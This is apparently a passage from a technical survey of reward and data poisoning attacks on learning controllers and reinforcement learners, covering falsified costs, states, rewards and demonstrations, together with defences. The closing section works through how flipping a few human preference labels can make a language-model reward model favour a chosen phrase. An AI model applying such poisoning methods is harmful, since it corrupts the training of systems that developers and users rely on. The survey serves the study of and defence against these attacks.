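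The vehicle's true weights are 1 for each position and velocity and 0.5 for each control. Removing all the weights along one direction in space changes Q by √2 and R by 0.5, about 1.91 in total. If the attacker leaves a tiny fraction of the weights in place, a tiny linear term can move the resting point anywhere along that direction. A total change of less than 1.92 can therefore make the vehicle come to rest 1,000 units away.

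### An earlier attack on batch data

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, had already attacked a batch LQR learner by changing its rewards. Their attacker can replace each reward with any number, and tries to make the learner adopt the target policy while keeping the vector of changes as small as possible.

The attacker must predict the learner's response, which is difficult because the learner fits a quadratic cost with constraints on Q and R. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains a second one. Ma and colleagues simplify it by requiring the solution of the unconstrained regression to satisfy the constraints. This makes the problem convex but can exclude workable attacks. In their illustration, a learner minimises (a + 3)² over nonnegative a and gets a = 0. The simplified problem requires the unconstrained minimiser,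 −3, to be nonnegative, so it has no solution.

Huang and Zhu present their formulation as an improvement because it is convex without this substitution and keeps the false signals consistent with a quadratic cost. However, the two formulations give the same attack, apart from the lower limit on R, when the attacker measures changes by the Euclidean norm and the true signals are exactly quadratic. The learner's estimates depend only on the part of the change that is itself a quadratic function on the recorded data. Any other change makes the attack larger without affecting the estimates, so the smallest attack leaves it out and keeps the signals consistent with a quadratic cost. Neither formulation lets the attacker exploit the learner's constraints by sending signals whose unconstrained fit is inadmissible and relying on the learner to correct it to the desired cost.

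Ma and colleagues use a vehicle that moves in a plane, with the same dynamics on each axis as the one-axis vehicle used earlier. The optimal policy under the true cost drives it to the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop near (0, 1). To ensure that the target policy is attainable, the researchers compute it as the optimal policy for a cost centred on (0, 1), using the learner's estimates of A and B. The policy learned from the falsified rewards matches the target in every printed digit. The change to the 400 rewards has a Euclidean norm of 0.73, about 0.65 per cent of the original rewards' norm of 112.94.

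(Their gain formula omits a factor of 2 in the control cost. The gains they print, −1.32 on position and −2.39 on velocity, belong to half the stated control weight, and the correct values are about −0.92 and −1.66. The attack works regardless, because attacker and learner use the same formula.)

Minimising the sum of absolute changes instead produced an attack that altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that such sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect. Whether they are harder to detect depends on what the learner checks. With exact data, ten altered rewards generally stand out as errors in an otherwise perfect quadratic fit, while an attack that alters all 400 to fit another quadratic leaves no such errors.

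### Parking the vehicle at the wrong point

Huang and Zhu test their attacks on the three-axis version of the vehicle, with a discount factor of 0.9. It starts at (1, 1, 0.5) with velocity (−1, −0.5, −1), and the true cost brings it to rest at the origin. The target policy has the same gain but an offset of

k† = (0.5316, 0, −0.5316)

which makes the vehicle stop at (1, 0, −1), a point they describe as dangerous.

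The data for the batch learner covered 400 steps under random controls. The false signals differed from the true ones by 2.21 in Euclidean norm, or 2.296 per cent of the norm of the true signals. The false signals led the learner to an offset of (0.581, −0.038, −0.531), which brings the real vehicle to rest at about (0.99, −0.01, −0.98).

The learned gain matches the one learned from clean data in every printed digit, but some of its entries differ from the stated target by 0.03 or more. If the attacker had imposed the stated gain exactly, the learner would have reproduced it, so the experiment probably used a target recomputed for the estimated dynamics, as Ma and colleagues did. That would be a sensible precaution, since small estimation errors can make the exact gain unattainable when the axes are identical.

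The online learner also ended up near the target after about 22 policy updates, with an offset of (0.523, 0.008, −0.514). Errors in its gain move the resting point to about (0.95, 0.02, −0.91). (The printed starting policy would make the vehicle unstable, although the algorithm requires a stabilising one. Several entries have probably lost a minus sign.)

According to Huang and Zhu, the true and false cost signals stay close once the system has stabilised near the origin, where both are close to zero. At the dangerous point, however, the true cost is 2 per step and the false cost is 0.58. The online learner could notice the difference with even one reliable measurement of its cost there.

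The attack does only moderate damage as measured by the true cost. The target policy differs from the optimal one by a constant push, so it adds the same discounted cost, about 3.1, from every starting state. Without disturbances, the total from the vehicle's starting state rises from 19.3 to 22.4, or by 16 per cent. The true cost has no term for the danger at (1, 0, −1), so these figures would not include the harm from a collision there.

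### What the false cost consists of

The online attack uses the cost with the smallest change in its parameters. The solution printed by Huang and Zhu contains two misprints. One entry of the linear term reads −1.6084 and should be −0.1608, and one entry of the control weights reads 2.095 and should be 0.2095. Symmetry suggests both corrections, and another of their results confirms them. They bound the error in each cost signal by

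1.088‖x‖² + 0.419‖u‖² + 0.306‖x‖

The three coefficients are the sizes of the changes to Q, R and q, and they add up to the reported total of 1.814, apart from rounding. With the misprinted entries, the second and third coefficients would be about 2.13 and 1.63.

Printed as a 6 × 6 matrix, the false state cost is hard to interpret. It becomes simpler in rotated coordinates. Let p, v and u now be the position, velocity and control along the direction from the origin to the dangerous point, so that p is the first coordinate minus the third, divided by √2. The dangerous point lies at p = 1.41. In both directions at right angles to this one, the false cost equals the true cost. Along the attacked direction the coefficients are:

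| Term | True cost | False cost | 0.162 × equivalent cost with μ = 16.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 1 | 0.433 | 0.432 |
| pv | 0 | −0.487 | −0.487 |
| v² | 1 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| u² | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| p | 0 | −0.205 | 0 |
| v | 0 | −0.227 | 0 |

The last column shows the cost Q(μ) from the one-axis family at μ = 16.75, together with its control weight of 0.5, all multiplied by 0.162. This matches the quadratic part of the false cost up to rounding. Since μ = 16.75 is the upper edge of the family, the attacker has shrunk the cost along one direction to about a sixth, added the largest admissible potential term and included a small linear term, which is the only one of these changes that affects the policy.

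### How much the ambiguity saves

The most obvious way to move the resting point is to centre the true cost on (1, 0, −1). This leaves Q and R alone and adds a linear term of size 2.83. But a reward for speed can replace part of a reward for position, as shown earlier. Any linear term with the same value of

0.09 · (coefficient of p) + 0.1 · (coefficient of v)

gives the same offset. The smallest one has coefficients of −1.27 and −1.41, and its size is 1.89.

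| False cost | Change in Q and R | Linear term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost centred on the dangerous point | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Smallest linear term alone | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Nearest false cost | 1.51 | 0.31 | 1.81 |

Splitting the linear term between position and speed reduces the original change by a third. Using the ambiguity in the weights as well reduces it by only another 4 per cent, but makes the linear term about six times smaller.

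The saving is small because weakening the weights incurs a penalty almost as large as that of the linear term it replaces. If the attacker multiplies all the weights along the attacked direction by s, the required linear term is also multiplied by s. Removing the weights altogether would incur a penalty of 1.91 and save 1.89, so scaling alone gives no net saving. Adding a potential term to the weakened cost raises the weight on p² back towards 1 without affecting the policy. For moderate reductions, this lowers the penalty for weakening to about 1.80(1 − s), against a saving of 1.89(1 − s). The attacker therefore keeps weakening the weights until no more of the potential term can be added to the state cost.

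A more distant target would make the linear term larger, and weakening the weights would save more. Beyond about 1.6 times the distance in this example, the best s falls to zero and no nearest cost exists.

### Why comparing costs at rest misses the attack

The false cost's optimal policy takes the vehicle to (1, 0, −1) and keeps it there, yet the cost looks almost harmless to someone who checks where it rewards the vehicle for standing still. At rest, the false cost is 0 at the origin and 0.58 at the dangerous point. Its lowest value, −0.02, is at (0.17, 0, −0.17), close to the origin.

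Without disturbances, the false cost along the attacked direction can be written as

0.162[(p − 1.41)² + v² + 0.5u²] − 0.32 + Φ(p) − 0.9Φ(p_next)

where Φ(p) = 2.71p² + 2.52p. The expression in brackets is the true cost centred on the dangerous point, and it alone determines the policy. The last two terms form a potential term.

While the vehicle stands still, p_next equals p, so the potential term adds 0.1Φ(p) to the cost at every step. This is 0 at the origin and 0.90 at the dangerous point, where it more than cancels the −0.32. The vehicle cannot avoid this apparent penalty by leaving, because driving inwards makes Φ(p_next) smaller, so less is subtracted from the cost at that step. The negative terms in pv and v reflect this by lowering the cost of outward motion and raising the cost of inward motion.

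The discounted total costs rank the options correctly. For a vehicle already at the dangerous point, staying there forever has a total cost of 5.8, and returning to the origin under the old policy has a total cost of 6.3. For a vehicle at rest at the origin, staying has zero cost, but driving to the dangerous point has a total cost of −0.51. The trip's negative costs come early, while the cost of 0.58 per step for staying at the dangerous point comes mostly later, when discounting has made it small.

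The attack depends on the learner's discount factor for the same reason. With the same false parameters, a learner that minimised the average cost per step would park the vehicle at (0.17, 0, −0.17), because only the cost at rest affects the long-run average. Checking a suspicious cost therefore requires computing its optimal policy with the discount factor the learner actually uses.

### Two measures of how much the attacker changed

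Huang and Zhu emphasise in their abstract that falsifying 2.296 per cent of the cost data was enough. The change in the parameters looks far larger. It totals 1.81, which is roughly 55 per cent of the sum of the norms of the true Q and R (2.45 and 0.87).

The 55 per cent change in the parameters and the 2.3 per cent change in the signals come from separate optimisations, so it does not follow that the first produces the second. The 2.3 per cent comes from the batch attacker, who used the estimated dynamics to choose the false cost that changes 400 particular signals least, and who could also adjust the constant. The online attacker used the false cost with the smallest change in parameters, which is 55 per cent. Huang and Zhu do not print the parameters behind the batch attack, and these may be very different from the ones analysed above.

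Each measure suits a different kind of access. An attacker who can edit a stored cost function cares how different the new weights look, while one who tampers with a stream of measurements cares how different the signals look.

### Falsifying the states instead

An attacker may instead have access to the sensors. King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, alter the recorded states of a continuous-time system and leave the controls and cost signals unchanged. They assume the learner already knows Q and R, because otherwise the unchanged costs might no longer match the altered states, but it has to estimate A and B from the record.

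The attacker looks for a false matrix Ã, as close as possible to the estimated A, for which the target gain is optimal under the true cost. The attacker then simulates this false system from the original starting state with the recorded controls, and replaces the real states with the simulated ones. Finding Ã is harder than finding a false cost because the Riccati equation contains the product of two unknowns, Ã and P, so the problem is no longer convex. King and colleagues solve it approximately by adjusting Ã and P in turn, with a growing penalty for violating the equations.

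In a random system with four states and two controls, the learned gain matched the target to within 0.02 in every entry but one, which was 9.22 instead of 9.36. The controlled system took much longer to settle than before. The second example is a car's active suspension, where the attacker's target was the gain for a much softer spring. The gain on body position moved from −0.31 to −1.70, close to the target of −1.74. The gain on wheel position moved only from 30.5 to 30.8, although the target was 32.1. The suspension took only slightly longer to reach equilibrium.

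False states can make an undiscounted learner's system unstable, which a false cost cannot do. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) add δ times the present state to each recorded next state, so the system's matrix A appears to be A + δI. Whatever gain the learner chooses, the eigenvalues of the true closed loop equal those of the apparent one minus δ. If the apparent loop is stable, its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, so with δ = 2 those of the true loop are all above 1 in absolute value.

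In the scalar example, a record falsified in this way follows x_next = 3x + u. With both weights equal to 1, the learner computes a gain of −2.70. This gain would multiply the state by 0.30 at each step if the record were true, but in the real system it multiplies the state by −1.70. The attacker does not need to know A, B or how the learner designs its controller. When the record is one continuous trajectory, Digge and colleagues build the false states in order, so that each agrees with the one before.

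Discounting weakens the protection against false costs. Huang and Zhu assume that the attacker wants a stabilising gain, and state that no other gain can be optimal for positive definite weights. The second claim holds only without discounting. For x_next = 1.04x + u and γ = 0.9, weights of 1 on the state and 10,000 on the control give an optimal gain of −0.003, under which the state grows by 3.7 per cent per step. This gain is optimal despite the growth because discounting shrinks future costs faster than they grow.

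The deceiver can also change the system itself while the learner gathers data. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect a system from an adversary who is trying to learn the most damaging linear attack on it. During the learning phase, the defender adds an extra feedback term to the real system, chosen to bring the adversary's learned gain close to a harmless one. The measurements are genuine, but the system they describe will have changed by the time the attack begins. The method works against any learning algorithm that finds the best attack for the system it observes, but the defender must know the system matrices and the adversary's objective.

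Consistent falsification of this kind is hard to detect from the data alone. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove that a learner cannot detect poisoned output measurements using only the stored data set. A learner with no other information about the true cost has the same difficulty when its cost signals are all computed from one false quadratic cost, because that cost fits them perfectly.

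## Reward poisoning in discrete problems, its limits and the defences

An attacker who can change the reward for every state and action of a Markov decision process can make any policy optimal. A reward of 1 for the target policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action is enough. Some linear-quadratic policies, by contrast, are not optimal for any allowed cost. In discrete problems, the attacker's limits come from the size of the change, the entries within reach and the way the learner generalises from one action to another. (Worked numbers with no named source are original calculations.)

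### The nearest false reward

As in the attack on the linear-quadratic learner, the attacker looks for the false reward r† closest to the true reward r. Let π† be the target policy and V† its value under the false reward. The attacker minimises

‖r† − r‖

subject to

V†(s) ≥ r†(s,a) + γE[V†(s')] + ε

for every state s and every action a other than π†(s). The margin ε is the amount by which the target action must beat the others. V† is linear in r†, so these are Ng and Russell's inequalities for inverse reinforcement learning with a margin added, and the problem is convex.

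Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.1, and ignores future rewards. An attacker wants the second action's reward to exceed the first's by 0.1. The false rewards closest to the true ones in Euclidean distance are 0.5 and 0.6, so each reward changes by 0.5.

Huang and Zhu (2019) use strict inequalities with no margin for discrete problems. There is then no nearest false reward, because the attacker can always move a little closer to the point where two actions tie. With a positive margin and Euclidean distance, there is exactly one nearest false reward. If the attacker instead wants to change as few reward entries as possible, the problem becomes combinatorial and much harder.

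Huang and Zhu's learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without estimating the transition probabilities. They prove that if the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same state and action, Q-learning converges to the action values that would be correct if the false costs were real. They call such attacks stealthy because the learner never receives conflicting costs for the same state and action.

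### A reservoir with three water levels

Huang and Zhu illustrate the attack with a hydroelectric reservoir. At each step the operator opens or shuts a valve that feeds the turbine. Negative costs represent income from electricity, and the discount factor is 0.8.

| Water level | Cost if shut | Cost if open | Next level if shut | Next level if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | −5 | full | full 0.3, medium 0.7 |
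| Medium | 6 | −10 | full 0.6, medium 0.4 | full 0.1, medium 0.2, low 0.7 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | full 0.1, medium 0.5, low 0.4 | low |

The best policy opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level so that the reservoir can refill. Suppose the attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full, which risks an overflow, and open when it is low, which leaves no water to generate electricity.

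An attacker who can alter every entry starts by choosing any costs for the target actions. Huang and Zhu pick 3 at the full level, 2 at medium and 1 at low. Under the target policy the reservoir stays full once it is full, and stays low once it is low, so the total discounted costs from those levels are 3/0.2 = 15 and 1/0.2 = 5. From the medium level the total is 7.14. Each remaining action must then cost enough to be worse than the target action. Opening the valve at the full level leads to an expected future cost of 7.6, so it must cost more than 7.4 now. By the same reasoning, shutting it must cost more than −2.34 at the medium level and more than −0.66 at the low level. Adding 1 to each threshold gives 8.4, −1.34 and 0.34. (Huang and Zhu print 10.86 instead of 8.4, which also works.)

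The attacker can change the learner's action in one state without access to that state, by falsifying a cost reported in another. If the reported cost of opening the valve at the medium level rises from −10 to 2, the learner still opens it there, but now also opens it at the low level. Storing water is no longer worthwhile, because releasing it at the medium level no longer brings a reward.

The attacker needs only one false entry in this reservoir example. If the attacker raises the cost of opening the valve at the full level from −5 to 39 and changes nothing else, the learner keeps the valve shut when the reservoir is full. Keeping it shut costs 9 per step and 45 in total, slightly less than opening it. At the low level the learner opens the valve, because refilling the reservoir would risk reaching the full level, where costs are high.

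Huang and Zhu give a test for whether an attacker who can change the costs in only certain states can induce a target policy, whatever the true costs are. The test depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In the reservoir example, access to the full level alone is enough to pass. The test fails if, for example, two actions in a state the attacker can't access lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Costs in other states then affect both actions equally, so only a difference in that state's own costs can make one action better than the other.

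The robust region described earlier, a ball around the true cost inside which no attack can succeed, gives a cautious limit here. Huang and Zhu set the cost of keeping the valve shut at the full level to 30 for this calculation, and their attacker wants to change only the action at that level. They find that no attack can succeed if it changes every entry by less than 3.53, but the smallest change that works is 17.66, five times as large. The bound allows for a change to build up over all future steps, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. In this case the build-up raises the values of both actions equally, so it does not help the attacker.

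### Rewards that depend on shared features

In a table of rewards, changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Many learners instead assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, so evidence about one action also changes their estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this protects the learner from poisoning in linear Markov decision processes, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s,a).

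The learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. It is a no-regret learner, meaning its average loss per episode relative to the best policy tends to zero as T grows. The size of an attack is the sum of the absolute changes it makes to rewards. A problem is attackable for a given target policy if, against every no-regret learner, some attack whose size grows more slowly than T makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

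Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues reduce this question to a convex programme. Let θ_h be the true reward weights at step h and θ†_h the false ones. The programme maximises ε subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a

φ(s, π†(s))'θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))'θ_h

‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. Here Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards. The problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

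The second condition leaves the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker alters the reward only when the learner takes a different action. A no-regret learner takes other actions less and less often once the target policy looks best, which keeps the total alteration small.

The features a learner uses can limit what an attacker can teach it. Suppose a car can drive at speed 1, 2 or 3, and the learner assumes that the reward for a trip is a + b · speed, with a and b unknown. The reward for speed 2 is always the average of the rewards for speeds 1 and 3, so no choice of a and b makes speed 2 strictly the best. An attacker therefore cannot teach the learner to prefer speed 2.

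Now suppose the true b is 0.1, the target is speed 1, and the learner knows that a = 0. The attacker would need to make the learner believe that b is negative. But every unaltered reward of 0.1 for a trip at speed 1 is evidence that b = 0.1, which implies that speed 3 would earn 0.3. The attacker would have to keep falsifying the rewards for the target speed, so the total falsification would grow in proportion to T.

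This protection disappears if a is unknown. The weights a = 0.2 and b = −0.1 also give a reward of 0.1 at speed 1, but they give 0 and −0.1 at the higher speeds. The attacker can report these false rewards whenever the learner drives faster, and no longer has to alter any rewards once the learner settles at speed 1.

A problem counts as robust if at least one no-regret learner resists every small attack. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear action values, and other learners may still be vulnerable. In the example with a = 0, a learner that kept a separate estimate for each speed would be easy to mislead, because unaltered rewards at speed 1 would not help it estimate the value of speed 3. The protection therefore requires both the features and a learner that uses them. When the largest ε is exactly zero, the proof covers only attacks of the form used in the programme.

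### Testing the criterion

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on four standard tasks. In three, the learner controls a running robot, a car that must climb a hill, or a pendulum. The fourth, FrozenLake, is a small grid. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained neural networks to find features that make them approximately linear. Because training is random, the same task produced some versions classified under the criterion as attackable and others as robust. For each task, they attacked 100 versions of each kind for up to 20,000 episodes.

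They judged the attacks in two ways. The first was whether the attacker's total cost levelled off, meaning that it fell below a straight line fitted to the early part of the run. The second was whether the learner showed the target behaviour, such as running backwards or climbing the wrong hill. The percentages show how often each result matched the prediction:

| Task | Attackable: cost | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
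|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Half-Cheetah (robot) | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

The agreement is high, although a finite run cannot prove how a cost grows in the long term. In 7 to 12 per cent of the versions classed as robust, the learner still learned the target behaviour. The results also reflect the learned features more than the tasks. If the robot task can be classed as robust or not depending on a random training run, it makes little sense to call the task itself robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their criterion may give no guarantee for the original environment.

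A further test on synthetic problems points to the same weakness. Adding noise to the reward weights hardly ever changed the verdict for problems far from the boundary, but for problems near it, agreement fell from 98 to 60 per cent at the highest noise level. Even small errors in the features often changed the verdict, and in practice the features are usually the part that has to be learned.

### Defence as a second inverse problem

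*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers a learner that, unlike those discussed so far, suspects an attack. The learner knows the transition probabilities and sees only the false rewards, but it assumes that the attacker changed the true ones as little as possible. It can then look for true rewards that would have led such an attacker to the false ones. This is another inverse problem, in which the learner tries to explain the attacker's behaviour.

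Their attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, that leaves the target policy's score at least ε above that of every other deterministic policy. They define a policy's score as its expected discounted reward times 1 − γ, and assume that every policy visits every state. The attacker has no reason to lower a competing policy's score more than necessary. If a competitor ends up exactly ε below the target, the attacker may have lowered its score by any amount. If the gap is larger, the attacker did not need to act against that policy.

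It is enough to consider competitors that differ from the target policy in a single state. Let ψ† be the share of discounted time that the target policy spends on each state and action, and ψ(s,a) the same for the policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target. The possible true rewards are then

r = r† + Σ α(s,a) · [ψ(s,a) − ψ†]

where the sum includes only the competitors that trail by exactly ε, and each α(s,a) can be any nonnegative number. The defender looks for the policy with the best score under the worst of these rewards. Since the α's have no upper limit, a policy that does badly in any of the added directions could have an arbitrarily low true score. The defender therefore excludes such policies and, among the rest, chooses the one with the highest score under the false rewards. This is a linear programme.

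In the example with two actions, the true rewards were 1 and 0.1 and the learner sees 0.5 and 0.6. The gap is exactly 0.1, so the true rewards could be 0.5 + α and 0.6 − α for any nonnegative α. A policy that takes the first action with probability p has a true score of

0.6 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

If p is below one half, a large α makes this arbitrarily bad. The best remaining choice is p = 1/2, which earns 0.55 whatever α is. Without the defence, the learner would take the second action and earn 0.1.

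Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence policy's true score is never lower than its score under the false rewards, which the learner can calculate. They also show that when actions have little effect on which states come next, the defence roughly halves a large loss from following the target policy, as it does here, from 0.9 to 0.45. In other problems there is no such guarantee, and for some true rewards the defence can do worse than the target policy by any amount.

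In an illustration of the defence on a chain of four states, the best policy has a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03. The illustration's caption appears to swap the target policy's true and false scores. The defence also clearly improved on the target policy in two larger environments, as long as the defender did not underestimate the margin.

### What the defence has to assume

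The defender needs an upper limit on the attacker's margin, ε. If there was an attack and the limit is high enough, the defender can read the true margin from the smallest gap in the false rewards. If the margin exceeds the limit, the defence has no effect and returns the target policy. In the two-action example, suppose the defender considers margins up to 0.2. An attacker who chooses 0.21 reports rewards of 0.445 and 0.655. This attack is only 11 per cent larger than the one with a margin of 0.1, but it defeats the defence.

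Setting the limit very high lowers the learner's reward when nobody has attacked. If the true rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, the suspicious learner still mixes the two actions evenly and gives up 0.05 in reward. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how to choose the limit against an attacker who knows the learner will defend itself.

The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. Suppose the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes instead of the Euclidean distance. Then no attack with a margin of 0.1 is smaller than leaving the first reward at 1 and raising the second from 0.1 to 1.1. The defender again mixes evenly and calculates a guaranteed score of 1.05. The true score is 0.55, so the guarantee is false, although the defence still helps.

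Noise makes the defence harder in practice. The defender has to identify competitors that trail by exactly the same amount, and small random errors in the poisoned rewards hide these ties. Banihashem and colleagues found that a looser tolerance made the defence more robust to such noise, but could make it worse when there was no noise.

### Learners trained against attackers

Another kind of defence assumes a limit on how often the attacker can interfere, but not that it makes the smallest possible change. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) lets the attacker falsify the reward in a fixed share of steps. The attacker tries to lower the learner's true reward and has no particular target policy.

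The learner studied by Sasnauskas and colleagues is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, trained on many related tasks. On a new task, its weights stay fixed and it adapts using the record of its own states, actions and rewards. False entries in this record can therefore mislead it after training has ended. To defend against this, they train the learner together with a population of attackers, one for each training task. The attackers learn which false rewards do the most damage, while the learner trains to predict the best action from the falsified record.

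They tested it on problems with five actions, whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each test lasted 500 steps, with false rewards in 40 per cent of them. The figures are the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, so lower is better:

| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random false rewards | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
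| Same transformer without this training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling (a standard method) | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust method that discards extreme rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the specially trained learner's advantage. If the attacker subtracts 2 from the best action's reward in 40 per cent of steps, that action's average reward falls by 0.8, and it looks like one of the worst. But a learner with prior knowledge that averages lie between 0 and 1 can identify most of these very low rewards as false. Against random false rewards, the specially trained learner did slightly worse than the others.

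The protection also depends on the kind of attacker used in training. Against an adaptive attacker, which reads the learner's record and adjusts its false rewards, the loss rose from 24.2 to about 88, which was no better than the loss with ordinary methods. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this loss to 37.1, but raised the loss without any attack to 21.3.

In a grid world with two goals, the specially trained learner earned 242 per episode and the ordinary transformer earned 144, each against an attacker trained for it. Without an attack they earned 267 and 307, so the special training reduced the reward by about 13 per cent. There is no proof that this training reaches a stable balance between learner and attackers. It also needs trustworthy practice tasks with known good actions, which may not be available for a wholly new problem.

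### Altered demonstrations

Altered demonstrations can mislead a learner that infers its reward from an expert's behaviour, even if the learner never sees a false reward. Many such learners choose feature weights so that the resulting policy has the same average features as the demonstrations. When the expert is very consistent, a tiny change in these averages can produce a large change in the weights.

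Suppose a soft-optimal driver with a temperature of 1 chooses between a safe and a risky road, and an observer uses these choices to infer how much the driver values safety. If the driver takes the safe road in 999 of 1,000 trips, the inferred value is log 999, or about 6.9. If an attacker changes nine of these safe trips to risky ones, the share of safe trips falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, and the inferred value falls to log 99, or about 4.6.

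The difference hardly matters on these two roads, where a check that compares average features would find a gap of less than one percentage point. But if the learner later faces a risky road that also saves time worth 6, it takes the safe road 71 per cent of the time with the true weight and only 20 per cent with the altered weight.

The scalar linear-quadratic system has the same weakness. If altered records change the estimated gain from −0.99 to −0.98, the inferred ratio of control weight to state weight roughly doubles, from 0.010 to 0.021.

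### False preferences

Language-model developers often learn a reward r from people's choices between two answers. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). This probability depends only on the difference in reward, and an attacker who reverses some of the recorded choices changes the inferred differences.

An attacker who reverses choices at random must change more than half of them to reverse the inferred order of two answers. A targeted attack can be much smaller. Suppose a data set has 100,000 comparisons, and in 100 of them exactly one answer contains a certain phrase. If people prefer the answer with the phrase in 30 of these cases and the answers are otherwise similar, the inferred reward for the phrase is log(30/70), or −0.85. Reversing 40 of the other 70 choices changes it to +0.85. This alters only 0.04 per cent of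 the data, and the learned reward remains accurate for almost all other comparisons. A model trained to maximise this reward can still use the phrase far more often than it appeared in the data.

As with the car, shared features can limit the damage. The attack is easy if the reward model can give the phrase its own weight. If the model can score the phrase only through features that also appear in thousands of genuine comparisons, those comparisons constrain the weights, and the attacker has to change many more choices. But this restriction also makes the reward model less flexible, so it may miss real preferences about the phrase.
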